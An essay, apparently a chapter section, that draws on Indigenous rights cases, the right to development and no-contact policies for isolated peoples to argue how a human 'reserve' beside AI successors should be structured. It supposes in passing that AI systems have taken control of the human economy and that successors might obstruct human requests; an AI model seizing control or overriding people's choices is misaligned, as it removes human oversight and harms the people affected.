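*R. v. Sparrow* (1990) concerned Ronald Sparrow, a member of the Musqueam band in Vancouver, who had fished with a 45-fathom net when the band's licence allowed only 25 fathoms. The constitution protected "existing" aboriginal rights, which the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted as rights that nobody had extinguished. The Court said these rights must be able to evolve and were not frozen at a particular date. The government could still regulate fishing, but it had to justify any interference with the rights, for example by the need to conserve fish. The Court confirmed an order for a new trial, at which these principles would apply.

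*Sparrow* concerned a right based on the band's own history rather than a treaty, and the Court protected fishing for food and for social and ceremonial purposes. Six years later, in *R. v. Van der Peet*, the Court required anyone claiming such a right to trace it to a practice integral to their culture before Europeans arrived. It held that the Sto:lo people had no aboriginal right to sell fish for money. Critics think this brought frozen rights back, because people could use modern nets but only for old purposes. A reserve run on this principle might let humans improve every tool they had at the signing but forbid anything they had not done by then, such as living around another star.

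In *R. v. Marshall* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of Donald Marshall, a Mi'kmaw man who had caught and sold eels without a licence and out of season. He relied on treaties of 1760–61, under which the Mi'kmaq agreed to trade only at British trading posts. By five votes to two, the Court decided that he was entitled to an acquittal. It held that the treaties protected a right to hunt, fish and gather, and to trade the products for "necessaries". In today's terms, it interpreted "necessaries" as a moderate livelihood, which includes "food, clothing and housing, supplemented by a few amenities", but not the accumulation of wealth. The government could limit catches to what would provide such a livelihood by present-day standards.

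This guarantees people a minimum that rises with living standards, but caps them not far above it. The surrounding society supplied the standard for the Mi'kmaq, but it is unclear whose standard would apply in a human reserve. If judges looked only at how people in the reserve already lived, the minimum could never rise, because the reserve's limits would determine how they lived. If judges looked at how the successors lived, a moderate livelihood might need more energy than Earth receives from the Sun. A vague standard can also cause lasting trouble. More than twenty years after the decision, the Canadian government had still not settled what a moderate livelihood was, and other fishers violently opposed a Mi'kmaw lobster fishery in Nova Scotia.

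American courts have been more willing to protect future uses. In 1888, the tribes of the Fort Belknap Reservation in Montana gave up a much larger territory in an agreement that did not expressly reserve any water. Settlers upstream later diverted the river. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the US Supreme Court upheld an order against the settlers, holding that the agreement had reserved water by implication. One purpose of the reservation was to help the tribes take up farming, and the land would have been almost useless for that without irrigation. The Court thus protected a way of life that the tribes were expected to develop after the signing.

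In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the government had reserved enough water for the future as well as present needs of five reservations along the lower Colorado River. Arizona wanted to measure those needs by the number of people likely to live there. The Court thought that number could only be a guess, so it instead allowed enough water to irrigate all the reservation land that could practicably be farmed. By analogy, an agreement could reserve all the energy that people could usefully collect within a region, even if they used hardly any at first.

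But the amount proved hard to change once it was fixed. Although the Court had allowed generously for future needs, tribes later asked for more water because the original calculation had left out some irrigable land. In 1983 the Court refused to reopen that part of the decision because so many people in the region depended on certainty about water.

A right to resources is also different from a right to help in obtaining them. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the US Supreme Court accepted that an 1868 treaty had reserved the water needed for the purposes of the Navajo reservation, but held by five votes to four that the treaty did not require the United States to take active steps to secure that water for the tribe. The four dissenting justices thought the Navajo were asking for something more modest, mainly that the government identify the water it held for them. A similar ruling would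 leave people with a valid claim to a distant star but no means of locating it, reaching it or finding out whether successors were using it.

### Sunset dates, reviews and rising floors

The failures of these promises suggest that any settlement should keep the successors' promise to protect people and leave them a minimum share separate from the human promise not to ask for more. The human promise can then lapse without ending the successors' promise.

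This may seem unfair to the successors, since only their side would be permanent. Jefferson's argument explains some of the difference. Digital minds could live indefinitely, so the successors who made the promise might still be there to keep it, while the humans who made theirs would be dead. New successors could object, on Jefferson's grounds, that they never agreed to give anyone energy. But they would have a duty not to kill people with or without a promise, and they would benefit from the peace that older successors had made.

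The terms differ mainly in what happens when circumstances change:

| Terms | What humans risk | What successors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ceiling | No improvement that needs a larger share | Only the original human share |
| Whole agreement expires | Their safety and the share itself | Stability, though they gain bargaining power |
| Only the ceiling expires | A deadlock over what replaces it | Certainty about regions people may later claim |
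| Periodic review, up or down | Losing resources they already depend on | Whatever the reviews grant, until a later review reverses it |
| Floor that can rise but never fall | Little, if someone enforces it | Every increase, including mistaken ones |

Suppose the settlement starts by giving people as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If reviews doubled that amount twenty times, people would have about a million times as much, but still only about one part in 2,100 of the Sun's output, and the successors would keep the rest.

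A floor that rose automatically by a fixed percentage would eventually exceed what the successors could supply, as any guaranteed rate of growth would. It would be better to raise the floor only after people have made good use of an earlier increase. Even then, mistakes are permanent if the floor can never fall. If there are 100 reviews and 5% of them grant an extra unit that turns out to be useless, people will end up with about five useless units. If reviews could also lower the floor, each mistake might last only one term.

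That is a good reason to make some increases temporary at first, but not to let a review reduce everything, because people might already have built homes and raised families relying on earlier grants. A reasonable compromise is a permanent floor that covers the original share and any increase people have come to depend on, with reviewable grants above it. The floor would need an exception for the very distant future, when there may not be enough energy left to meet it.

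Successors would lose some certainty under this arrangement, as Madison predicted property holders would, but the loss could be small. If reviews took place every 100 years and each had a 1% chance of leading people to claim a particular region, the average wait for a claim would be 10,000 years. A solar collector that repaid its cost within a century would still be well worth building there.

The agreement would also have to specify what happens if a review ends without a decision. If the ceiling stayed in place, successors could make a temporary limit permanent by refusing every request. If it lapsed, people could start using the regions held open for them, and successors who wanted a different outcome would have to offer something in exchange.

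## The right to development as a model

Anyone reviewing the size of the human share would need a standard for what people are owed. International law already contains one claim to improvement itself, the right to development. Villaroman (2011) recounts in *Rescuing a Troubled Concept* that developing countries first asserted this right in the 1960s, when they had won political independence but were still much poorer than their former rulers.

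### The Declaration and the draft covenant

The UN General Assembly recognised the right on 4 December 1986 in Resolution 41/128, the *Declaration on the Right to Development*. The United Nations records 146 votes in favour, one against (the United States) and eight abstentions.

The Declaration's preamble describes development as an economic, social, cultural and political process that aims at the "constant improvement" of everyone's well-being. Article 1 entitles "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy this development. It recognises peoples' full sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. States have the main duty to make development possible, at home and by cooperating with each other, and individuals share some of the responsibility. The Declaration does not specify a sufficient rate of growth or standard of living.

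The Declaration isn't a treaty, and the only treaty that recognises the right is the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981). A UN working group finished a draft covenant in July 2023, and the Human Rights Council sent it to the General Assembly for negotiation. In November 2024 an Assembly committee passed a resolution that took note of this step by 129 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions, according to Third World Network. Global Policy Forum reports that Chile abstained because it thought the right's content and scope were still unclear.

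The covenant is still a draft in late 2026. India called for its early adoption in September, according to The Tribune's *India affirms commitment to inclusive development, international cooperation, multilateral reform*. Mussi (2026) warns in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development* that the negotiations may be long.

One clause of the draft covenant would require states to ensure that their decisions did not compromise later generations' ability to realise their own right to development. A state that joined the covenant and then accepted a human reserve with a permanent ceiling on development would probably break the covenant.

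### Sengupta's reading

The economist Arjun Sengupta, the UN's first independent expert on the right, interpreted it as a right to a process in which all human rights and freedoms grow together. He represented development as a list of how fully people enjoy each right:

*R = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)*.

Development improves if at least one item on the list rises and none falls. Sengupta included economic growth because most rights cost money to fulfil, but he counted only growth achieved in ways that respect people's rights.

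Suppose we score people's health, education and political participation out of 10, and all three start at 5. Successors take over the government, and health rises to 9 and education to 8, but participation falls to 3. The total has risen from 15 to 20. By Sengupta's rule this still violates the right to development, because people have lost some of their say in how they live. A static reserve that kept all three scores at 5 would take nothing away, but it also wouldn't provide the improvement that people have a right to.

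The rule often doesn't rank two improvements. If one policy would raise health and another would raise participation, and neither would lower anything, both are acceptable. That leaves the choice to the people concerned, which is an advantage if successors would otherwise choose for them. In other cases the rule is too strict, since it rules out even an enormous gain in health that slightly reduces some other right.

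### Who holds it, what it covers and who must provide it

Critics have doubted whether the right to development is really a right. The political scientist Jack Donnelly called his 1985 article about it *In Search of the Unicorn*. Ibhawoh's *The Right to Development* (2011) quotes others who described the right as "catastrophic" and a "total failure". Most of the critics' objections concern who holds the right, what it includes and who has a duty to fulfil it.

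During the drafting, richer states argued that human rights belong only to individuals, while poorer states wanted a right for whole peoples. The Declaration gives the right to both. Donnelly feared that governments would use a right to development to excuse repression. A right held by a people does make this easier, because a government can claim to speak for the people it represses. The best reply is that a people can also use the right against its own government.

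The content of the right is harder to define, because the Declaration covers almost everything a society might want. Sengupta's rule can identify some violations, but neither he nor the Declaration explains how much improvement would be enough. Mihir Kanade, a former chair of the UN's expert body on the right, therefore goes too far when he calls its vagueness a myth and says that Article 1 makes its main features clear. The right to health has much the same problem, but courts manage to apply it.

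The objection about duty-bearers is the most serious. If individuals, states and the international community all share a duty, each can leave it to the others. A state's duties to its own people are reasonably clear, but a rich country's duties to a poor one are not. Mussi notes that a 2025 study by the UN's expert body set out principles for cooperation without specifying any minimum level of aid. Humans living beside AI successors would mostly be relying on duties like those of rich countries to poor ones, because their claims would be on far more powerful outsiders.

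### The Endorois case

Article 22 of the African Charter gives all peoples a right to economic, social and cultural development "with due regard to their freedom and identity". The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights first explained what this requires in *Centre for Minority Rights Development v Kenya* (2009), a case about the Endorois, a herding community of about 60,000 people.

The Endorois had lived around Lake Bogoria for centuries. Kenya made the area a game reserve in the 1970s and moved them to drier land nearby. By the community's account, officials promised fertile plots for 400 families, a quarter of the tourist revenue and 85% of the jobs. Only 170 families received money, and not until 1986. Elders commonly reported losing more than half their cattle.

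Kenya replied that communities should contribute to the whole society's well-being and not selfishly care only for their own. This is much like the argument that AI successors would make better use of resources. Kenya also pointed to free primary schools, support for farmers and the elected councillors who represented the Endorois. The Commission accepted that income from the reserve had paid for many useful projects, but found that Kenya had violated the right to development.

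In the Commission's view, development is both a means and an end, so a state can violate the right through either an unfair process or a bad result, and Kenya had violated it in both ways. Officials presented the reserve to the community as already decided. The community's representatives couldn't read the documents, and many families thought they would be allowed back. The Commission said the state needed free, prior and informed consent for any project with a major impact on the community's territory.

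As for the result, the Endorois had lost pasture, clean water, the medicinal salt licks their cattle needed, and any choice about where to live. The Commission cited Sengupta's point that a state can't decide where people should live just because housing is available there. Food aid was therefore not enough, and the community's "capabilities and choices" had to improve. The Commission recommended that Kenya return the land, pay compensation and royalties, and open jobs in the reserve to the Endorois. It did not set a growth rate or a target income.

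The decision supports a guaranteed minimum more strongly than an open-ended claim, because the Endorois had lost land they were already using, whereas humans in a reserve might lose only opportunities they had never had. The Commission also found violations of the rights to property, religion, culture and natural resources, and most of its remedies could have followed from those alone. But requiring that people's choices improve goes further than giving back what they lost. By that standard, a reserve that fed and housed everyone well could still violate the right to development if people had never agreed to its limits and could not hope for wider choices.

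### Which parts carry over to successors

The right to participate in development carries over well to humans living beside AI successors. Successors would need human consent before building a swarm of solar collectors that would dim the sunlight reaching Earth, but not before settling a distant galaxy. Votes alone would not be enough, because successors could easily outnumber humans in any shared assembly. The Endorois faced a similar problem, since they had elected councillors but shared their councils with other communities.

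Informed consent would be harder to obtain than in Kenya, because humans might not be able to understand the successors' plans, no matter how clearly the successors explained them. The Commission made the stronger party responsible for explaining its plans. Successors who could not explain a project's consequences should therefore prefer a project they could reverse if people later objected.

The principle of choice also applies to AI successors. If they offered people excellent homes in a reserve but no possibility of living elsewhere, they would be making the mistake that Sengupta described. But the Endorois wanted to keep herding cattle, so a right to development also protects people who choose to change very little.

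Control over resources carries over only in part. In a case about gold mining on the land of the Saramaka people in Suriname, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the state had to consult them, assess the damage and share the benefits. Gold had no traditional role in their culture or economy, but the Court reasoned that mining it would affect the rivers and other resources they needed to survive. The Commission applied the same reasoning to ruby mining near the Endorois. By analogy, humans could claim a say in projects that affected Earth and a share of the proceeds, even if they had no use for the materials involved. But this reasoning gives them hardly any claim to a star whose use would not affect them.

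Article 22 might support a broader claim, because it refers to the "equal enjoyment of the common heritage of mankind", and the Moon Agreement counts the Solar System's resources as part of that heritage. However, an equal claim would give humans less if successors shared it. The Commission identifies a people by features such as a common history, culture, territory and economic life, and groups of successors could easily have most of these. The Charter was obviously written with humans in mind, but excluding successors for that reason alone would be hard to defend if they had the same moral status as humans. The right therefore gives humans a claim to develop alongside successors, but not priority over them.

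The historical basis for the right to development is the part that applies least to AI successors. Former colonies could argue that richer countries had taken their land, labour and minerals. They could also expect to catch up, because their people had the same abilities as anyone else. AI successors might have harmed nobody and might be better than humans at almost everything. Humans would have a stronger complaint if AI systems had taken control of an economy that people built, but many successors would have come into existence long after the takeover.

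The right also depends on duty-bearers recognising the same law. Kenya was bound by the Charter and answered the complaint under it, yet the Commission could only make recommendations, and in 2013 it was still calling on Kenya to carry them out. The draft covenant would create a body of experts who could comment, when people asked them to, on harm caused by states' failure to cooperate, including states that had not joined. The experts would not rule on formal complaints or punish anyone. *From NIEO to Now and the Unfinishable Story of Economic Justice* (2013) asks why fifty years of attempts to make international law serve development achieved so little. Developing countries had a large majority in the General Assembly for most of that time. Humans would have much less influence over successors, so the right could not compel successors to treat people fairly, though it could guide those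 who already wanted to.

### Whether successors must help or only stay out of the way

The draft covenant divides a state's duties into three kinds, and the last column applies them to successors.

| Duty | What it asks of states | What it would ask of successors |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Do not damage people's development, at home or abroad | Do not block human projects or take over human territory |
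| Protect | Stop companies and others from damaging it | Stop rival successors from doing so |
| Fulfil | Take active steps to improve it over time | Share knowledge, energy or transport |

Even among states, help is the most disputed part of the right. Mussi points out that neither the Declaration nor the draft covenant explicitly obliges rich countries to transfer resources. Fikre, in *The Politics Underpinning the Non-Realisation of the Right to Development*, argues that emphasising aid instead of broader cooperation politicised the right and made it harder to realise. International organisations would have a lighter duty than states, because they would only have to avoid helping or forcing others to break the covenant. Mussi criticises this as too narrow, but powerful AI successors would probably ask for similar terms.

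However, a duty not to obstruct is more demanding than it sounds when one side controls almost everything. If a landowner buys all the land around a village and forbids anyone to cross it, he can't claim he is merely declining to help the villagers travel. Similarly, successors who owned every asteroid and refused people a site for a telescope would be obstructing them.

The Endorois decision suggests that successors who took a region people would otherwise have come to use should offer them access or a replacement. Kenya had closed off the Endorois' old pasture, so it had to provide suitable grazing land, or compensation and a share of the benefits. Like Nozick's condition on appropriation, the successors' duty would protect a claim to asteroids better than one to distant galaxies.

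A general duty to help would need a limit. The main UN treaty on economic and social rights commits each state to fulfilling them progressively, using "the maximum of its available resources". Applied to successors with billions of galaxies, that standard could require almost unlimited transfers of resources that could do an enormous amount elsewhere. A duty to give a small fraction would be more reasonable. The UN's aid target for rich countries is 0.7% of national income, which most of them miss. If successors gave humans 0.7% of the Sun's output, people would have about 140 billion times as much energy as they use now.

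The case for a duty not to obstruct is therefore much stronger than the case for a general duty to help. Successors should also help where they have closed off an option, or where helping requires almost no effort or resources, as with sharing a cure. People should be free to refuse help, because it can come with conditions that narrow their choices. If successors offered to carry settlers to another star but insisted on deciding how the settlers lived there, the settlers would have more territory but less control over their own development.

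## Isolated peoples and the ethics of keeping a group unchanged

Some Indigenous peoples already live beside a far more powerful society and refuse nearly everything it offers, including help. Several governments have responded by staying away from them and trying to keep everyone else away. This is the closest existing parallel to a human reserve beside AI successors. People defend this policy for two reasons that are easy to confuse: the group has chosen to stay apart, and its way of life should be preserved as it is.

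Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Survival, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, uses "uncontacted" for people who avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. They know outsiders exist, and most have metal tools they traded for, took or found.

Scholars give much lower numbers. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, cite estimates of 30 to 50 isolated societies in the region. Part of the difference comes from how groups are counted. Brazil lists each group separately even when several probably belong to the same people, and Survival follows this practice. For example, Brazil lists eight isolated Yanomami groups, while Walker and colleagues recognise only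 one.

Both sources agree that most of the groups are small and in danger. Survival, a campaigning organisation, estimates that more than 90 could disappear within ten years if present threats continue. Logging alone directly threatens nearly 65% of the groups.

### Why governments stopped seeking contact

For decades, Brazil sent expeditions to contact isolated peoples. Bina Matis, who lived through one, told Survival that an aircraft dropped machetes, axes and blankets over the village, and that officials then arrived and hung up knives and pans. People who visited the officials' camp caught pneumonia, and many died. Such losses were common. According to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, the Nambikwara lost 90% of their population between 1948 and 1956.

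In 1987, Brazilian specialists met to review this work. Their report called contact teams "the spearhead of a complex, cold and determined society" and said they often led people to their deaths. Field agents who had seen the results pressed for a change, and the government soon adopted a no-contact policy. Agents of FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, now look for footprints, gardens and abandoned shelters, and try to keep intruders out. In 1998, Brazil fully recognised the Massaco territory for a people no outsider had yet seen. But 36 of the groups on Survival's list still live on land with no protected status.

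India eventually adopted a similar policy toward the Sentinelese, who live alone on an island the size of Manhattan in the Bay of Bengal. From the 1960s to the late 1990s, officials occasionally brought them coconuts and other gifts. The Sentinelese accepted some, but fired arrows at visitors who came too close. India has since abandoned its plans for contact, and in 2025 the authorities arrested a man who had landed briefly. Its policy is less protective on Great Nicobar, where a planned port and other developments threaten the Shompen, most of whom also avoid outsiders.

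The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published *Directrices de Protección para los Pueblos Indígenas en Aislamiento* (2012) after consulting seven South American countries. The guidelines support non-contact and treat isolation as an exercise of self-determination, a people's right to decide its own future. They also cover people who have recently come into contact.

### The case for controlled contact

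The American anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015) challenged this consensus in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*. They thought that leaving isolated groups alone merely exposed them to accidental contact with smugglers, loggers and miners. They wanted governments to plan each contact and send doctors and interpreters prepared to stay for at least a year, according to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*.

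Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used satellite images to track the gardens and villages of eight isolated groups for 10 to 14 years, and found evidence that such groups may not survive alone. Only one group was large and growing. The other seven each had fewer than about 120 people and showed no sizeable growth. Walker and colleagues recommend well-organised contact with groups that are not growing, or better government protection of the land if a group refuses peaceful contact.

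The number of people contact would kill is uncertain. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed a mean of 25% of the population within a year, and a median of 18%. Death rates fell over time, and the paper's model predicts 10% for a contact in 2015. Every epidemic since 2000 killed less than 5%, but there were only four, and two were outbreaks of hepatitis, which seldom kills.

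Good medical care greatly reduces deaths from contact. When missionaries and anthropologists treated a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay in 1978, only one person died. In another Ache community, a missionary family gave continual care, and none of the 35 people died from the contact. But missionaries who had cared well for the Yora in Peru took leave after about six months, and dozens of people died within weeks. Safe contact therefore depends on a government keeping medical staff in a remote forest for years.

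Feather (2015), in *Isolated tribes*, doubts that governments would do this. Peru had already opened roughly a third of a reserve for the Yora to gas extraction, and he expects companies wanting timber or oil to take over any programme of contact. In the same issue of *Science*, the anthropologist John Bodley adds that contact may mean isolated peoples join the world's poor.

Survival International (2015) replied that the editorial's own examples of contact had been catastrophic. In *Defending tribes' right to remain uncontacted* (2015), Survival's director, Stephen Corry, cited Brazil's decades of contact missions and the experience of Sydney Possuelo, a former head of FUNAI. Possuelo had once believed that a mission with enough doctors and medicine could avoid deaths, but he found that people died anyway.

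More recent satellite evidence is more favorable to the no-contact policy. The 2023 study by Walker and colleagues found that the largest known isolated population, 500 to 1,000 people in the Brazilian state of Acre, was clearing 17% more land each year. At that rate the cleared area doubles in under four and a half years, much too fast for births alone to explain. Walker and colleagues think steel tools explain part of the increase, but that the population is probably growing too. They call this tentative support for non-contact. They still worry about smaller groups, including a village in Peru of probably fewer than 50 people that has left no trace in satellite data for five years.

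Together these studies make a good case for protecting land first. They don't settle whether a tiny group already under attack would be safer with a well-run medical team, and the answer could easily differ between groups.

### The judgment on the Tagaeri and Taromenane

In March 2025, an international court ruled on the rights of isolated peoples for the first time. The case concerned the Tagaeri and Taromenane, who live among oil fields in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 1999 Ecuador created a zone for them and banned drilling and logging there, but it did not fix the boundary until 2007 and never kept intruders out effectively.

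The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' press release *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025) says that any assessment of a state's conduct must start from non-contact and respect for the choice of isolation. The court found that Ecuador had violated the peoples' rights to property, self-determination and a dignified life, among others, and that it needed an effective way to determine whether the zone should grow as the peoples moved. The Environmental Defense Fund explains that states must treat the decision to stay isolated as a rejection of any policy that could force contact. But the court also said that respecting non-contact "doesn't mean abandoning this population to its fate", as quoted in Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025).

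The judgment also deals with two sisters, aged about six and two, whom attackers seized in 2013. Ecuador let the girls grow up in separate communities, at first in the care of the people who had taken them, and ignored their opinions when making decisions about their lives. The court found that this violated their rights too, even though isolation was no longer possible for them.

### Protecting a choice or preserving a way of life

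If a group changes its mind, a policy that protects its choice must change too, but a policy of preservation need not, because it is based on the value of the way of life itself. Cohen's argument for keeping particular valuable things explains why someone might care about preserving that way of life.

But it is hard to say which version of a way of life to preserve. Walker, Kesler and Hill think that the Mashco Piro of Peru, now nomadic hunter-gatherers, probably gave up farming under pressure from outsiders. If so, an effort to preserve their way of life would have protected farming before that change and nomadic foraging after it. The people in Acre are changing too, and now have better tools than their grandparents had and have spread into new settlements. Non-contact doesn't stop such changes, so in practice it protects a group's choice much better than it preserves the group's culture.

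The two aims recommend different policies in three difficult cases.

| Case | To protect choice | To preserve the group as it is |
|---|---|---|
| A member wants to leave | Let her go, and make it safe for her to return | Discourage her from leaving |
| A child has a curable disease | Offer treatment if it is safe and the family will accept it | Withhold treatment that would change how people live |
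| The group cannot know what it is refusing | Respect the refusal for now, and be ready if people ask | Keep the group from finding out |

A group may decide to stay apart even though some of its members want to leave. If a woman walks out of the forest and the state sends her back, it is confining her. The state can still ask her to be vaccinated before she visits her family, because she could bring home a disease to which they have no immunity. Her departure may also hurt those who stay. Walker and colleagues put the smallest group with reasonable prospects at 30 to 50 people, while *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* suggests about 100, so a few departures could matter a great deal. But shrinking villages everywhere lose young people to cities, and few of us think the villages may forbid them to go.

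**A child with a curable disease.** Suppose a doctor could save the child, but the visit has a one-in-ten chance of starting an epidemic that kills 10% of a group of 100. The expected number of deaths from the visit is

*100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1*,

so on average the doctor costs as many lives as she saves. If better precautions cut the chance of an epidemic to one in a hundred, the expected loss falls to 0.1 and the argument from disease is much weaker. The family might still refuse. Courts in many countries order blood transfusions for children whose parents object, but a doctor who forced her way into an isolated village could start a fight in which several people died. If the parents brought the child out themselves, neither reason would apply, and only preservation would give anyone a reason to turn them away.

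Help can also do more harm than good. In 1991 the Juma, a Brazilian people reduced to a handful by massacres and disease, asked for help for a man attacked by a jaguar, but he died. Seven years later FUNAI moved the remaining six people to another territory more than 500 kilometres away, where two of them died. The survivors did not return until 2013. People will be reluctant to ask for a doctor if they could lose their home afterwards.

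The Sentinelese shoot arrows at visitors to keep them away, but they cannot know all that they are refusing. They have probably never heard of a measles vaccine, for example, so their hostility does not show whether they would want one. Walker, Kesler and Hill report that people they interviewed after contact unanimously said they had stayed isolated mainly from fear of slavery and extermination, and that people want steel tools and new ideas. In very different testimony collected by Survival, Wamaxuá Awá, whom outsiders first contacted in 2009, said he would tell his uncontacted relatives to stay in the forest because there was nothing for them outside.

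We cannot learn from either set of interviews what people who are still isolated would want. Fear of massacre is an excellent reason to refuse contact, even if it is the only one. Outsiders cannot explain what they have to offer without making the contact that the group is refusing, but they can remove the reason for fear by keeping armed intruders away, and then wait. Feather recommends this, with emergency medical help ready if a group does come out. People may die of curable diseases in the meantime, but waiting leaves the decision open, and an epidemic would not.

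### A boundary that insiders can open

The case for not contacting isolated peoples rests on disease, violence and their apparent refusal of contact. Little of this would apply to humans living beside peaceful successors. Successors could explain a treatment by message without endangering anyone, since messages don't spread disease. People would also know roughly what they were missing and could ask for it explicitly.

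Suppose people in a reserve ask for a cure for ageing, and successors refuse because they value human life as it has always been. The parallel on North Sentinel Island would be the Sentinelese asking for a doctor year after year while the Indian coast guard turned every boat away. Nobody who defends the present policy would defend that. The Endorois decision also counts against such a refusal, since it required a people's choices to improve.

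The precedent therefore supports a boundary that keeps successors out until the people inside decide to open it. One person could decide alone on some matters, such as a medical treatment. Others, such as publishing the answers to open scientific problems, would affect everyone, so people would need to decide together. Any communities that wanted nothing to do with successors could have their own protected areas within the reserve, provided that their members could leave.

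Successors could also abuse an open boundary. Survival points out that contact can be forced even when the isolated group makes the first move, for example when loggers have destroyed its hunting grounds. If successors dimmed the sunlight reaching Earth and then offered everyone a home elsewhere, the resulting requests to leave would not be free choices either.

The precedent gives less support to a claim to more territory. The Ecuadorian zone might have to grow because the Tagaeri and Taromenane move around as they hunt and gather, and may depend on land outside its boundary. By analogy, humans could use the judgment to ask for a boundary that included everything their lives already depended on, such as the sunlight that reaches Earth, but not to claim a star that nobody had visited.
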